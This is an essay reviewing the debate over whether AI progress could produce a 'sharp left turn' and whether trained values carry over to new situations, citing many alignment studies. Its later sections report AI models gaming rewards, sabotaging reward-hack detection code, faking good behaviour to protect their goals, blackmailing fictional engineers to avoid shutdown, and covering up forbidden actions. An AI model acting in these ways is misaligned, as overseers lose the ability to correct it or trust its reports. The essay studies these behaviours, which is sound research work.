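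Pope says that to repeat the human leap by the same mechanism, a developer would have to build an inner learner whose objective leaves out human values, give it about a billion times more optimization than the outer process, and let it run unsupervised. Mowshowitz asks in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* why the factor has to be a billion. An inner learner could cause trouble once it outperformed whatever was supposed to control it at the relevant tasks. That is a good reason to worry about a smaller gap in optimization, though the resulting leap would also be smaller.

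In-context learning is the most likely place to find waste. Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher who replied to Pope in 2023, gave the example of explaining something new to GPT-4 and then opening a new chat, where the model no longer has that information.

A commenter under Pope's essay raises a similar point about reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. Another reader replies that developers can train a model on the contents of its reasoning, while a genome can't record what an animal saw. Developers also save agents' notes and train new models on text that older ones wrote. So AI systems lose a lot of what they learn, but developers can recover it a little at a time, which makes a sudden jump in capabilities less likely.

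### What made humans different?

Kulveit mainly objects that we don't know enough about the origins of culture to be confident in Pope's explanation. Other animals also pass on more than genes. Some teach their young, beavers leave dams to their offspring, and mothers influence their offspring through hormones and conditions in the womb. Monkeys have mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another perform it. These make up about 10 percent of the neurons in two areas of the monkey cortex. If imitation was already possible on that scale, and preserving what others had learned was so valuable, it is odd that monkeys got almost none of the benefit.

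One reader replied that these channels are far weaker than speech. A young beaver that inherits a dam hasn't learned how to improve it, and an animal that copies a movement doesn't thereby learn why it works. This reply defends the general idea that people were the first to keep improving on what earlier generations knew, but it doesn't show that a wider channel between generations caused the change.

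Kulveit suggests that the turning point may have been the start of a second kind of evolution, in which ideas spread and compete. An idea lasts only if each person who has it passes it on to more than one other person, on average. Suppose 100 people know how to make fire. If each teaches 0.9 people in the next generation, only 35 will know after ten generations. If each teaches 1.1, about 260 will. A small, smooth improvement in teaching can therefore determine whether a skill dies out or spreads.

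Luck could matter as well. Kulveit imagines a world in which repeating a particular 128-bit string gives an ancestor a magic spell and a 50 percent fitness advantage. Ancestors might have had the capacity to pass the string on long before anyone stumbled on it. Real candidates for such a discovery include fire, which reduces the energy people need for digestion, and symbolic language. Studying modern humans can't show whether their ancestors already had the capacity they needed, because human genes have since had perhaps ten thousand generations to adapt to culture.

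Kulveit shares Pope's scepticism about drawing firm lessons from human evolution. He argues that Pope hasn't ruled out a sudden leap in AI, but he doesn't conclude that one will happen. His position seems right, and it also weakens Soares's case, since a precedent that nobody understands is poor evidence about when or how sharply AI will change.

### Two routes that Pope leaves open

Pope still thinks AI could progress very quickly. AIs might do AI research and produce better AIs, which would do the research faster still. Progress would then speed up sharply around the time AIs contribute more than people do. AIs might also gather their own training data. To get better at bioengineering, for example, an AI could run and analyse experiments much faster than human scientists do.

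He expects either route to be gentler than the human leap, because neither suddenly introduces a vastly faster learning process and researchers can study early versions of both. He also expects the gains to be less general. People became good at so many things by gradually extending what they taught each other, so he sees no reason for an AI to improve suddenly in a field without new data from that field.

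Better data has already driven much of the progress in pretraining. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, paired model designs and training texts from different years between 2019 and 2025. In their small-scale tests, better text made training 12 times more efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. A 12-fold gain over six years is about 50 percent a year, which is fast but gradual. An AI that collected and tested its own data could make faster progress, but experiments on cells or materials would still take time.

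Mowshowitz replies that the mechanism Pope describes is the same as the human one, since people also work out better ways to train other people and create lessons specifically for their children. If AIs could do research as well as people, with many copies working at high speed, he sees no reason progress wouldn't become orders of magnitude faster. Agriculture developed over millennia, industry over centuries and information technology over decades. He thinks AI could go from speeding up research to vast superintelligence within a few years, which seems to him sharp enough to count as a left turn.

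Pope answered that a sharp left turn, as he and Soares define it, requires existing safeguards to break down at the same time as abilities progress rapidly. Mowshowitz expects the safeguards to break down anyway once abilities grow enough, but that claim needs separate support, because his comparison with culture concerns only the speed of progress.

### Generating, selecting and accumulating ideas

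Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor analogy but thinks Pope's account of progress is incomplete. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, he lists three ingredients that evolution, science and individual learning share: a way to generate new variations or ideas, a way to select the ones that work, and open-ended accumulation, in which later ideas build on earlier successes without a fixed limit.

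Pope emphasises how much people can communicate to each other. Language models also take in a great deal of human knowledge, so he expects no sudden change like the one speech and writing brought. Byrnes says this argument covers only how ideas are generated and transmitted. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, even without new data, because they can tell which of their ideas make sense and build on those.

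Software can do some of the selecting. A chess program can check who won, and a proof checker can confirm a formal proof. Pope describes how a model could use such a check to train itself. The model would produce many answers, keep those that score well, train on them and repeat. This works as long as the score reflects how good the answers are. He thinks it does in chess and mathematical proof, but not in most practical fields.

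Byrnes adds that people built most of mathematics without proof checkers, by developing a sense of what was plausible and elegant. He calls this sense discernment and says it can improve with practice. It matters most in fields such as law, business and military strategy, where no program can check the answer. Discernment also weakens Pope's point about data, because a scientist with good judgement can learn more from a few experiments, or from published papers, than one with poor judgement can learn from many experiments.

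### Do AI systems now have all three?

In January 2025, Byrnes wrote that publicly available models did not have the full set "to any significant degree". At that point, AI had not independently proved any long-standing mathematical conjecture.

AI systems have since proved conjectures that had been open for decades, and teams of AI agents work on projects for days. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a page of short posts by a LessWrong user, mentions an OpenAI model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. Byrnes's statement is now out of date for mathematics, as he had warned it might soon be.

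These systems can clearly generate ideas, but they must also be able to select among them without relying only on a proof checker. A checker can confirm a finished proof, but it is little help in deciding which of a hundred approaches deserves several days of work. An AI that finds a long proof therefore needs some of the discernment Byrnes described, at least in mathematics.

Accumulation is more limited. Agents can build on their own results during a project by saving them as text, though they often fail to complete a long series of linked tasks. The weights of deployed models mostly stay fixed, so lasting improvement usually requires developers to train a new model. Still, a proved theorem is a permanent gain, because any later agent can look it up and use it.

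So the full set now exists in mathematics, though people still do part of the accumulation. We know less about fields where results can't be reliably checked. The change took almost two years and several generations of models. This fits Byrnes's guess that the transition would be more gradual than a single training run, but he thought it might take only a couple of years.

Byrnes separates this kind of learning from AIs building better AIs, which he compares to early humans breeding more intelligent children. People did not get from stone tools to nuclear weapons that way. Measurements of the speed of AI research are therefore direct evidence about Pope's research route, but only indirect evidence about the transition Byrnes has in mind.

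### A jump or a steeper curve?

If a new training method raised every later model's score by ten points but left yearly progress the same, a graph of scores would show a jump. If the method instead doubled yearly progress, the graph would show a steeper curve. Soares seems to predict something like a jump, or a curve so steep that people would have little time to react.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 studying whether the pace of AI progress there had changed. Its staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as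 fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in computation doesn't explain it. Suppose the pace of progress has doubled from 1 to 2. If the contributions add, AI accounts for 0.8 of the new pace, or 40 percent. That would put Anthropic short of the point where Pope expected a sharp bend. This estimate is crude because people and AIs work on the same projects, so their contributions don't separate neatly.

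Outsiders can't check most of this. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

dprkay (2026) interprets the published data differently in *dprkay's Shortform*, also on LessWrong, and finds that they fit a jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, together with a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. METR had already argued against a jump without a change in slope.

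*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a collection of posts that its author still adds to, gives a reason to doubt that AI assistance caused the acceleration. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models and AI agents were still too weak to help much with research. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Perhaps each company got a one-time speedup from large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, and Anthropic got its speedup later. If so, the acceleration need not lead to further acceleration.

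Past AI progress makes it plausible that a new training method could produce both a jump in capabilities and faster progress afterward. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that reasoning models, which were trained with a new method, brought a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

The most dramatic change is in pretraining. OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its base models on a fixed sample of its own code. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants companies to use loss as a shared measure for safety standards (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these figures on behalf of METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until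 February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

If OpenAI's figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct token rose by a factor of

e^0.022 ≈ 1.02 a year before the change, and e^0.156 ≈ 1.17 a year after it

Its growth thus rose from 2 percent a year to 17 percent. The lines the three researchers fitted meet where the growth rate changes, so their graph shows a bend rather than a step.

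There may be an ordinary explanation. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of research and a backlog of computing power in quick succession. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026, known as Spud, as the result of two years of research. This would be a small version of the unused surplus that Pope thought AI lacked. At the old rate, two years of missing progress would come to 0.044, which the new rate covers in just over three months:

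0.044 / 0.156 = 0.28 years

By gw's estimate, five or six months separated Spud from the next major model, so a backlog of that size would already have run out. But the old rate was low partly because pretraining had stalled, and the true backlog may have been larger. Loss figures from 2027 should help settle this, because progress should slow once any backlog is gone.

Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve and noted that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026).

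The reverse can happen too. The Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss broke its trend in 2026, but two capability indexes, the ECI and the MCI, did not. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use several tokens of output. Loss measures one token at a time, but most useful work takes many. A sevenfold change in loss therefore doesn't mean that models are becoming useful seven times as fast.

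The table compares these changes with two earlier ones that Epoch AI describes in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The second row uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks an AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person.

| Measure | When the pace changed | New pace compared with old |
|---|---|---|
| Best ECI score from any developer | April 2024 | 1.9 times |
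| METR's time horizon | October 2024 | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's version of the ECI | October 2025 | 1.9 times |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | February 2026 | 7.1 times |

These are mainly steeper curves, with some smaller jumps when companies introduced new methods. They are far smaller than the change Pope attributes to human culture. A 100,000-fold increase in pace would take about 17 doublings, and Anthropic's index shows roughly one.

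More doublings could still follow the first. METR found no bottleneck that would obviously stop research from speeding up further, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes that AI assistance caused most of the change and will keep compounding, which nostalgebraist disputes. The measurements also mostly cover tasks with clear answers, and METR's evaluators, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that progress is getting harder to measure. AI could suddenly master a field that nobody tests without any of these graphs showing it.

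### What speed leaves undecided

None of these graphs measures whether AIs do what their developers want. Faster progress is neither necessary nor sufficient for models to become badly behaved. METR drew a similar distinction in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, although it thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

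Pope had a separate reason to expect models to keep behaving well as research sped up. In 2023 he listed eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capability, and he didn't expect any of the 88 pairs to interfere catastrophically. Some defenders of this view argue further that good behaviour generalizes more easily than ability. Pope's own claim was an untested judgement, and he recommended testing random pairs. He also thought that letting models choose their own training data was riskier than letting them speed up research, because models get their values mostly from that data and those values could drift if the models kept choosing it.

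Mowshowitz thinks compatibility at one level of ability is little evidence of compatibility at a much higher level, where he expects current techniques to fail. Human history doesn't settle this disagreement, because nobody was checking people's behaviour and correcting their drives while their abilities grew. Developers can do both with AI models, but faster progress leaves them less time. If models now gain in six months what used to take a year, developers have half as long to find out whether a safeguard still works before the next model arrives.

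## Do values taught in training carry over to new situations in current models?

Soares predicted that trained good behaviour would fail once an AI's abilities spread to new fields. Nobody can test that on an AI whose abilities haven't spread in this way, but researchers can train a current model in one kind of situation and see how it behaves in another.

The two analogies predict different results. On the evolution analogy, training leaves a model with habits that served its trainers' aim during training. When conditions change, the habits stop serving that aim, as happened with our taste for sugar and with the CoinRun agents that ran past the coin. On the learning analogy, training strengthens the concepts a model was using when it earned a reward, so a lesson should affect everything else the model uses those concepts for. A child who gets away with stealing sweets may start lying as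 well, and a child whose parents praise her for admitting she broke a window may become more honest about homework.

Both analogies allow for failure, so a badly behaved model isn't automatically evidence for the evolution analogy. The pattern of where trained behavior holds and fails is more informative. If training instills habits, they should hold in conditions that resemble training and lapse elsewhere. If it teaches concepts, they should also apply in situations that look quite different but mean something similar, and changing what the training means to the model should change what carries over.

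### Do values or abilities travel further?

Yudkowsky and Soares think abilities generalize further than good behaviour. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued the opposite in *Alignment likely generalizes further than capabilities* (2024), and Pope has made a similar case. As Byrnes summarises their argument in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, people usually find it easier to know what they want than to work out how to get it. Byrnes, for example, does not know how to make a super-plague but firmly opposes anyone making one. So if developers can give an AI human preferences at all, those preferences will already cover things nobody yet knows how to do. An AI that is unsure can ask a person or act cautiously.

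This is convincing as an argument about knowledge, because a language model can recognise that poisoning a reservoir is wrong whether or not it could plan the crime. Byrnes objects that the argument takes the AI's motivation for granted. An AI that keeps developing new ideas will change the concepts it thinks with and the actions open to it, and he doubts that a trained motive to be obedient or helpful will necessarily survive those changes.

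One reply Byrnes considers is that people could stay involved at every step and clarify their wishes as new options appear. Most people use AI this way now, but he doesn't expect that to last. Another is that an AI might be inventive only at its assigned task, such as designing a protein, and never look for new ways to satisfy its own drives. He considers this neither safe by default nor doomed. A third is that developers might tie an AI's motives directly to a learned concept such as human welfare, which Ev, the designer in his story, could not do. He knows of no precedent that shows how such a motive would hold up over years of independent learning.

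A commenter on the essay is more hopeful about that last option and expects values based on concepts to carry over to new situations much better than human drives, which respond to simple sensations.

Byrnes also thinks that following human preferences won't always be enough. For example, he believes governments fund research on dangerous viruses even though its risks far outweigh its benefits. An AI that talked officials out of funding it would be relying on its own judgement instead of theirs, and Millidge doesn't explain in his argument where such good judgement would come from.

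Tests on current models can check an assumption in Millidge's argument, that training can give a model values that apply beyond the training cases. They can't settle Byrnes's objection, because the experiments so far mostly change a model's situation and leave its knowledge much the same.

### A narrow lesson that spread

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model a little further, using 6,000 examples. In each example, an assistant answered a request for code with code that had a security hole, and didn't mention the hole. Afterwards, the model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked about topics unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

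A second model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, so that gibberish wouldn't count. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. It was 20 percent on eight questions that Betley's team selected, and 6 percent on 48 that the team had fixed in advance.

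In a comparison experiment, the user requested the insecure code for a computer security class. The code was nearly the same, but most of the broad misalignment disappeared.

That comparison is the best evidence here for the learning analogy. Natural selection favours whatever behaviour works, and no explanation can come with it. But people learn different lessons from the same act depending on its purpose. Few apprentice locksmiths become burglars, for example, though they practise picking locks. However, a programmer wouldn't start praising dictators after a month of writing careless code, so human learning would not have led anyone to expect such a wide effect.

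There are two main kinds of explanation for the spread. In one, the model infers from the training examples what sort of character would write them, and then plays that character everywhere. In the other, the spread is a by-product of optimization, because some of the weight changes that help the model write insecure code also affect unrelated behaviour.

Nadaf tested these explanations on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 14 billion weights. Before any harmful fine-tuning, the model read the same responses twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after an instruction describing the speaker as careful. The words were identical, so any difference in the model's internal activity came from who it had been told was speaking. This activity can vary along 5,120 directions. Nadaf found the four that best captured the difference in each of four unrelated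 subjects, including programming and sport. If the subjects had nothing in common, the expected overlap between two such sets would be

4 / 5,120 = 0.00078

The average overlap was 0.513, about 657 times as large. So the model already had something like a general idea of a reckless character, which it used across subjects.

Nadaf then blocked those directions throughout a harmful fine-tuning run, and none of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 27.7 percent without the block. Blocking the same number of random directions made no difference. When Nadaf strengthened the reckless directions in the original model, which had received no harmful training, up to 45.4 percent of its answers were misaligned. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects also caused more broad misalignment than concentrating it in one, as we would expect if the data served as evidence about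 a character.

These results favour the first explanation, with important reservations. The block also stopped the model from learning the narrow lesson it was being trained on, so it may simply have prevented the training from working. Nadaf's runs on insecure code did not reproduce the original comparison. After training on insecure code, 1.8 to 5.2 percent of answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 percent after training on the educational version. The expected difference appeared only in the first training step, which pushed the model slightly further towards misaligned answers when the code had no educational purpose.

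*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's internal activity on test questions before narrow fine-tuning predicts how well aligned its answers will be afterwards. So the spread of misalignment depends partly on what was in the model beforehand. Someone who prefers the evolution analogy could still call the reckless character a proxy, since the fine-tuning rewarded insecure code and the model picked up something else. That description is reasonable after the fact, but the analogy gives no reason to expect this particular proxy.

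*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the reason for the spread as still contested. It also cites evidence that the measured rate can change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that the usual score doesn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability.

### Cheating with permission

Few developers would deliberately train a model to write insecure code, but models do learn to cheat during ordinary reinforcement learning by getting a high score without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. A model might make a testing program stop early and report success. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a pretrained model documents about such tricks, then trained it on coding tasks they knew a model could cheat on, taken from Anthropic's real training.

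The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time. It cooperated with malicious users, and it sometimes reasoned about behaving well to hide its aims.

The researchers tried to repair the model with ordinary safety training on chats. It then behaved well in chats but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. The evolution analogy predicts this failure, in which good behaviour is confined to conditions like those in training. A more varied set of safety exercises worked better.

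Another remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated, but its broader misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 percent. As with the security class, the rewarded behaviour was the same and only its meaning changed. Because the training tasks were realistic, this result supports the learning analogy more strongly than Nadaf's result with a small model weakens it. The remedy is incomplete as a safety measure because the model still learns to cheat.

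Each analogy fits one result from the same series of experiments. The model generalized the bad lesson through something like a concept of being a cheat, but it applied the corrective lesson only in the setting where it had learned it. Neither analogy explains why the bad lesson generalized so much better than the corrective one.

### What models read about AI

Models can also carry good lessons over to new situations, at least when they learn them from text early in training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. Each version processed 500 billion tokens of web text, then 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text in midtraining, the stage between pretraining and post-training. The researchers filtered most discussion of AI out of one version's training text. For two others, they added synthetic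 documents that showed AIs behaving badly (in one version) or well (in the other) in high-stakes situations. These documents made up about 1 percent of each version's training text.

The researchers then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' official goals or to the AI's own. Of these scenarios, 2,671 came from articles and similar material about AI safety, and the synthetic documents covered situations like them. The other 1,503 came from textbooks, and none of the documents covered them.

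| Text about AI in training | Misaligned choices, topics covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

A model that guessed at random would make the misaligned choice half the time, so the ordinary model's 45 percent doesn't indicate strong bad intentions. The rise to 51 percent is small. The fall to 9 percent is much larger, and it carried over almost completely to topics the documents had not covered. In this experiment good values generalized while bad ones didn't, the reverse of what happened with cheating.

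The difference also lasted after all four models went through identical post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with extra text about well-behaved AIs made the misaligned choice 9 percent of the time on the covered topics, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. Adding the documents only in midtraining gave most of the benefit, and scores on tests of general ability fell by at most 4 percentage points.

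After post-training, the model trained on more text about badly behaved AIs also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to target in post-training if the model has learned it clearly. Neither analogy would have led us to expect this result.

These results may be weak evidence about real behaviour, because choosing between two printed options is much easier than acting well during a long task. The textbook questions changed the topic but kept the format. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a similar experiment with more varied tests. Training on documents about good or bad AI behaviour affected the model's answers to questions close to the training material, but the effect faded as the tests became less similar. In realistic chats and agent tasks, a model trained on documents about aligned AIs scored about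 the same as one trained on documents about misaligned AIs. This is closer to the pattern expected from the evolution analogy, although a weak lesson of any kind might fade in the same way. OpenAI describes the results as early and has not ruled out other versions of the method.

### Teaching reasons

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to train this behavior out of its Claude models. The main tests were honeypots, made-up situations that give an AI a strong goal and a tempting but unethical way to achieve it. The unethical options were blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

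They first wrote thousands of situations similar to the tests and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses in which the AI resisted the temptation. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour on the three tests after different kinds of training.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Situations like the tests, where the AI acts well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
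| The same, where the AI also explains its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More examples with explanations | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Examples of the right action had surprisingly little effect, even though the training situations closely resembled the tests. Adding explanations helped far more. The last row is the most striking because the training was so different from the tests. In the training chats, the AI advised a user facing a dilemma, whereas in the tests the AI faced the dilemma itself and could act. Training on advice worked about as well as training on situations that closely resembled the tests, and it used a twenty-eighth of the text.

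Nearly all the benefit came from the quality of the reasoning in the advice, and the model learned very little from the dilemmas themselves. In the final step of preparing the data, a Claude model rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent, hardly better than with no extra training.

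Under the learning analogy, good values should spread this way. An explanation gives the model a concept that applies to new cases, while an example alone can teach it only what to do in similar cases. Evolution has no equivalent, because a genome can give an animal a fear of heights but can't explain why falling is dangerous.

The experiments also include a clear failure of the kind the evolution analogy predicts. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations like the tests, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those training situations, so a developer who looked only at the blackmail score would have wrongly thought the problem was solved.

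Kutasov and colleagues think the original failures came from gaps in training. Almost all the safety training for the Claude 4 models used chats without tools, while the blackmail tests required the AI to act through tools. They suspect that when training hadn't covered a situation, the model treated it as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about AIs in fiction. In one test, misbehaviour was much more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which supports this idea.

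To change those expectations, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs. None of the stories were about blackmail, but the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. Training on documents can also change what a model learns from later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show that two models given identical alignment training can adopt different values if they were first trained on different descriptions of their intended behaviour.

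Much of this resembles the way children learn from stories and explanations, but the effect of the name has no good human counterpart, since people don't become less honest when someone gets their name wrong. A language model can produce many characters, and safety training seems to attach good values to one of them more firmly than to the rest. Even after the additional training, models gave different answers when asked about Claude's beliefs than when asked about their own.

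### Why the successes and failures can both be real

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team gave a much less encouraging summary of the same kind of work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentioned incidents outside these experiments in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real people's computer systems or tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

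The two accounts are compatible. *Teaching Claude Why* focuses on the best methods Anthropic found after trying many data sets, though it also reports several that worked badly. Lindsey describes how such training usually turns out. Together they suggest that good values can carry over to very different situations but often don't, and that developers can't yet reliably predict when they will. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully understand why some of their methods work.

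Other recent work shows that fixes for known problems can carry over to some new situations. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods for ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also helped on a test the agents hadn't used, in long simulated conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. But public tests could already measure all ten problems, and we would expect training to be easiest for such problems.

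The result most relevant to Byrnes's objection comes from Kutasov and colleagues, who continued training several versions of a smaller Claude model with reinforcement learning and found that the benefits of the documents and explanations lasted. This result is encouraging, but the test was quite gentle because the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour. A harder test would reward behaviour that conflicts with the values taught earlier, such as cheating. The researchers say they don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that encourage it.

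Even someone impressed by current models can therefore remain pessimistic. Hubinger (evhub on LessWrong) wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current models are "pretty well aligned", but that he was still very worried about future ones.

### Models that reason about their own training

Language models' training data includes a great deal of text about how developers train language models, and some models now take this information into account. A gazelle, by contrast, can't work out which of its habits natural selection favours, let alone change its behaviour to influence the result.

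*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned that its answers might become training data and so affect how later models behave. Højmark and Newman noticed this while reviewing standard tests of the model for Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Nobody had prompted the reasoning, and the tests didn't mention training. In the examples they found, the model seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted. Anthropic has reported a training episode in which Claude Mythos 5.2 considered how its answer might affect its own honesty, though the company did not judge the episode to be misaligned.

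A model with bad goals could reason in the same way and behave well in training so that training doesn't change those goals. Developers would then see good behaviour that didn't reflect the model's values. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit grew out of reinforcement learning, in which models had already begun to reason at length about tests and rewards.

The learning analogy fits better here than the evolution analogy. People often consider how an experience will change them, as when someone refuses a drug because they fear addiction, and children sometimes tell their parents what the parents want to hear. But a child starts out knowing far less about the process shaping it than a pretrained model does, as Turner noted about rewards.

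If this reasoning becomes common, it could help good values survive further training, which would partly answer Byrnes, but it would protect bad values just as well. The values a model has before it can reason this way would then matter a great deal, which gives developers another reason to pay attention to what models learn about AI in pretraining.

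## How much should an analogy count once models can be studied directly?

Researchers can find out whether a current Claude model resorts to blackmail without relying on an analogy, by putting it in a tempting situation and seeing what it does. They can't test models that don't exist yet, so forecasters disagree about whether human evolution still counts as evidence of how those models will behave, and about how much experiments on today's models should outweigh it.

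### When a historical case is evidence

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope argues that if we understand what caused the human leap in abilities, and that cause is absent from AI development, then evolution should play no part in forecasts of AI progress, even as an illustration. He thinks both conditions hold, because he attributes the leap to culture preserving knowledge that used to be lost when individuals died.

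He illustrates the rule with a fictional carmaker, EVO-Inc, whose cars sometimes explode. Other carmakers worry that theirs will too, until they learn that EVO-Inc is run by "insane space clowns" who use landmines as hubcaps. A company with ordinary hubcaps has nothing to learn from those explosions. If it tried to learn from them anyway, it might put armour between the driver and the wheels, which wouldn't stop the fuel tank from catching fire.

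In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Mowshowitz objects that this standard would rule out most or almost all arguments from historical comparison. He would learn something even from the landmine example. If a company that used landmines had come to dominate the car market, he would trust companies less to notice obvious dangers.

He also considers a hypothetical history in which civilisation took millions of years to develop, with slow and steady gains, and people consciously tried to maximize their genetic fitness. He says it would be crazy for that history not to change our expectations about AI, so what actually happened must also be evidence, pointing the other way.

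The logic is sound, but it doesn't show how strong the evidence is. Suppose someone gives a 50 percent chance to an AI sharp left turn, and thinks the human leap was certain if AI is heading for one and 98 percent likely if it isn't. Learning about the human leap then raises the 50 percent to

0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.98) = 50.5 percent

Learning that no such leap had occurred would have cut it to zero. So the real history provides almost no evidence, even though the imaginary one could provide a lot.

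Pope replied to Mowshowitz that evolution's peculiar arrangement made a leap almost certain, whether or not optimization generally tends to produce leaps, and that Mowshowitz's imaginary world is nearly impossible. Soares's argument works only if the leap would have been unlikely without such a tendency. Kulveit points out that nobody understands the origins of culture very well, which is a reason to be less sure than Pope that a leap would have happened anyway.

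Pope also argued that evolution and AI development can have the same causes but different results, because a cause can play a different role in each. For example, more optimization brings more progress in both. That implies continued improvement along the current trend in AI, but an explosion of progress in human history, where culture suddenly let people build on what earlier brains had learned. Another possible rule is that learners do what they are trained to do. A model would then behave in use much as it did in training, but people in different centuries, whom Pope treats as separate training runs, would behave very differently. Evidence from human history could confirm both rules without giving us a reason to expect trouble from AI.

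Mowshowitz accepted that such differences weaken a comparison but denied that they usually make it worthless. He thought people cite evolution because the mechanisms aren't obvious to them until they have seen the result. That is a good reason to use evolution to generate hypotheses. But once someone has proposed a mechanism, we can check whether AI training has it, and what we find should count for more than the original resemblance.

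The same standard applies to comparisons Pope likes. Mowshowitz noted that Pope often cites parallels between humans and AIs when they suggest a good outcome. Pope answered that some lessons carry over because brains and artificial networks have components that play similar roles. For instance, people learn from far less data than GPT-4 did, so more data-efficient designs must be possible. That inference is safe because a single example proves that something is possible, but predicting how reliably training will give an AI good values requires a much closer match between humans and AIs.

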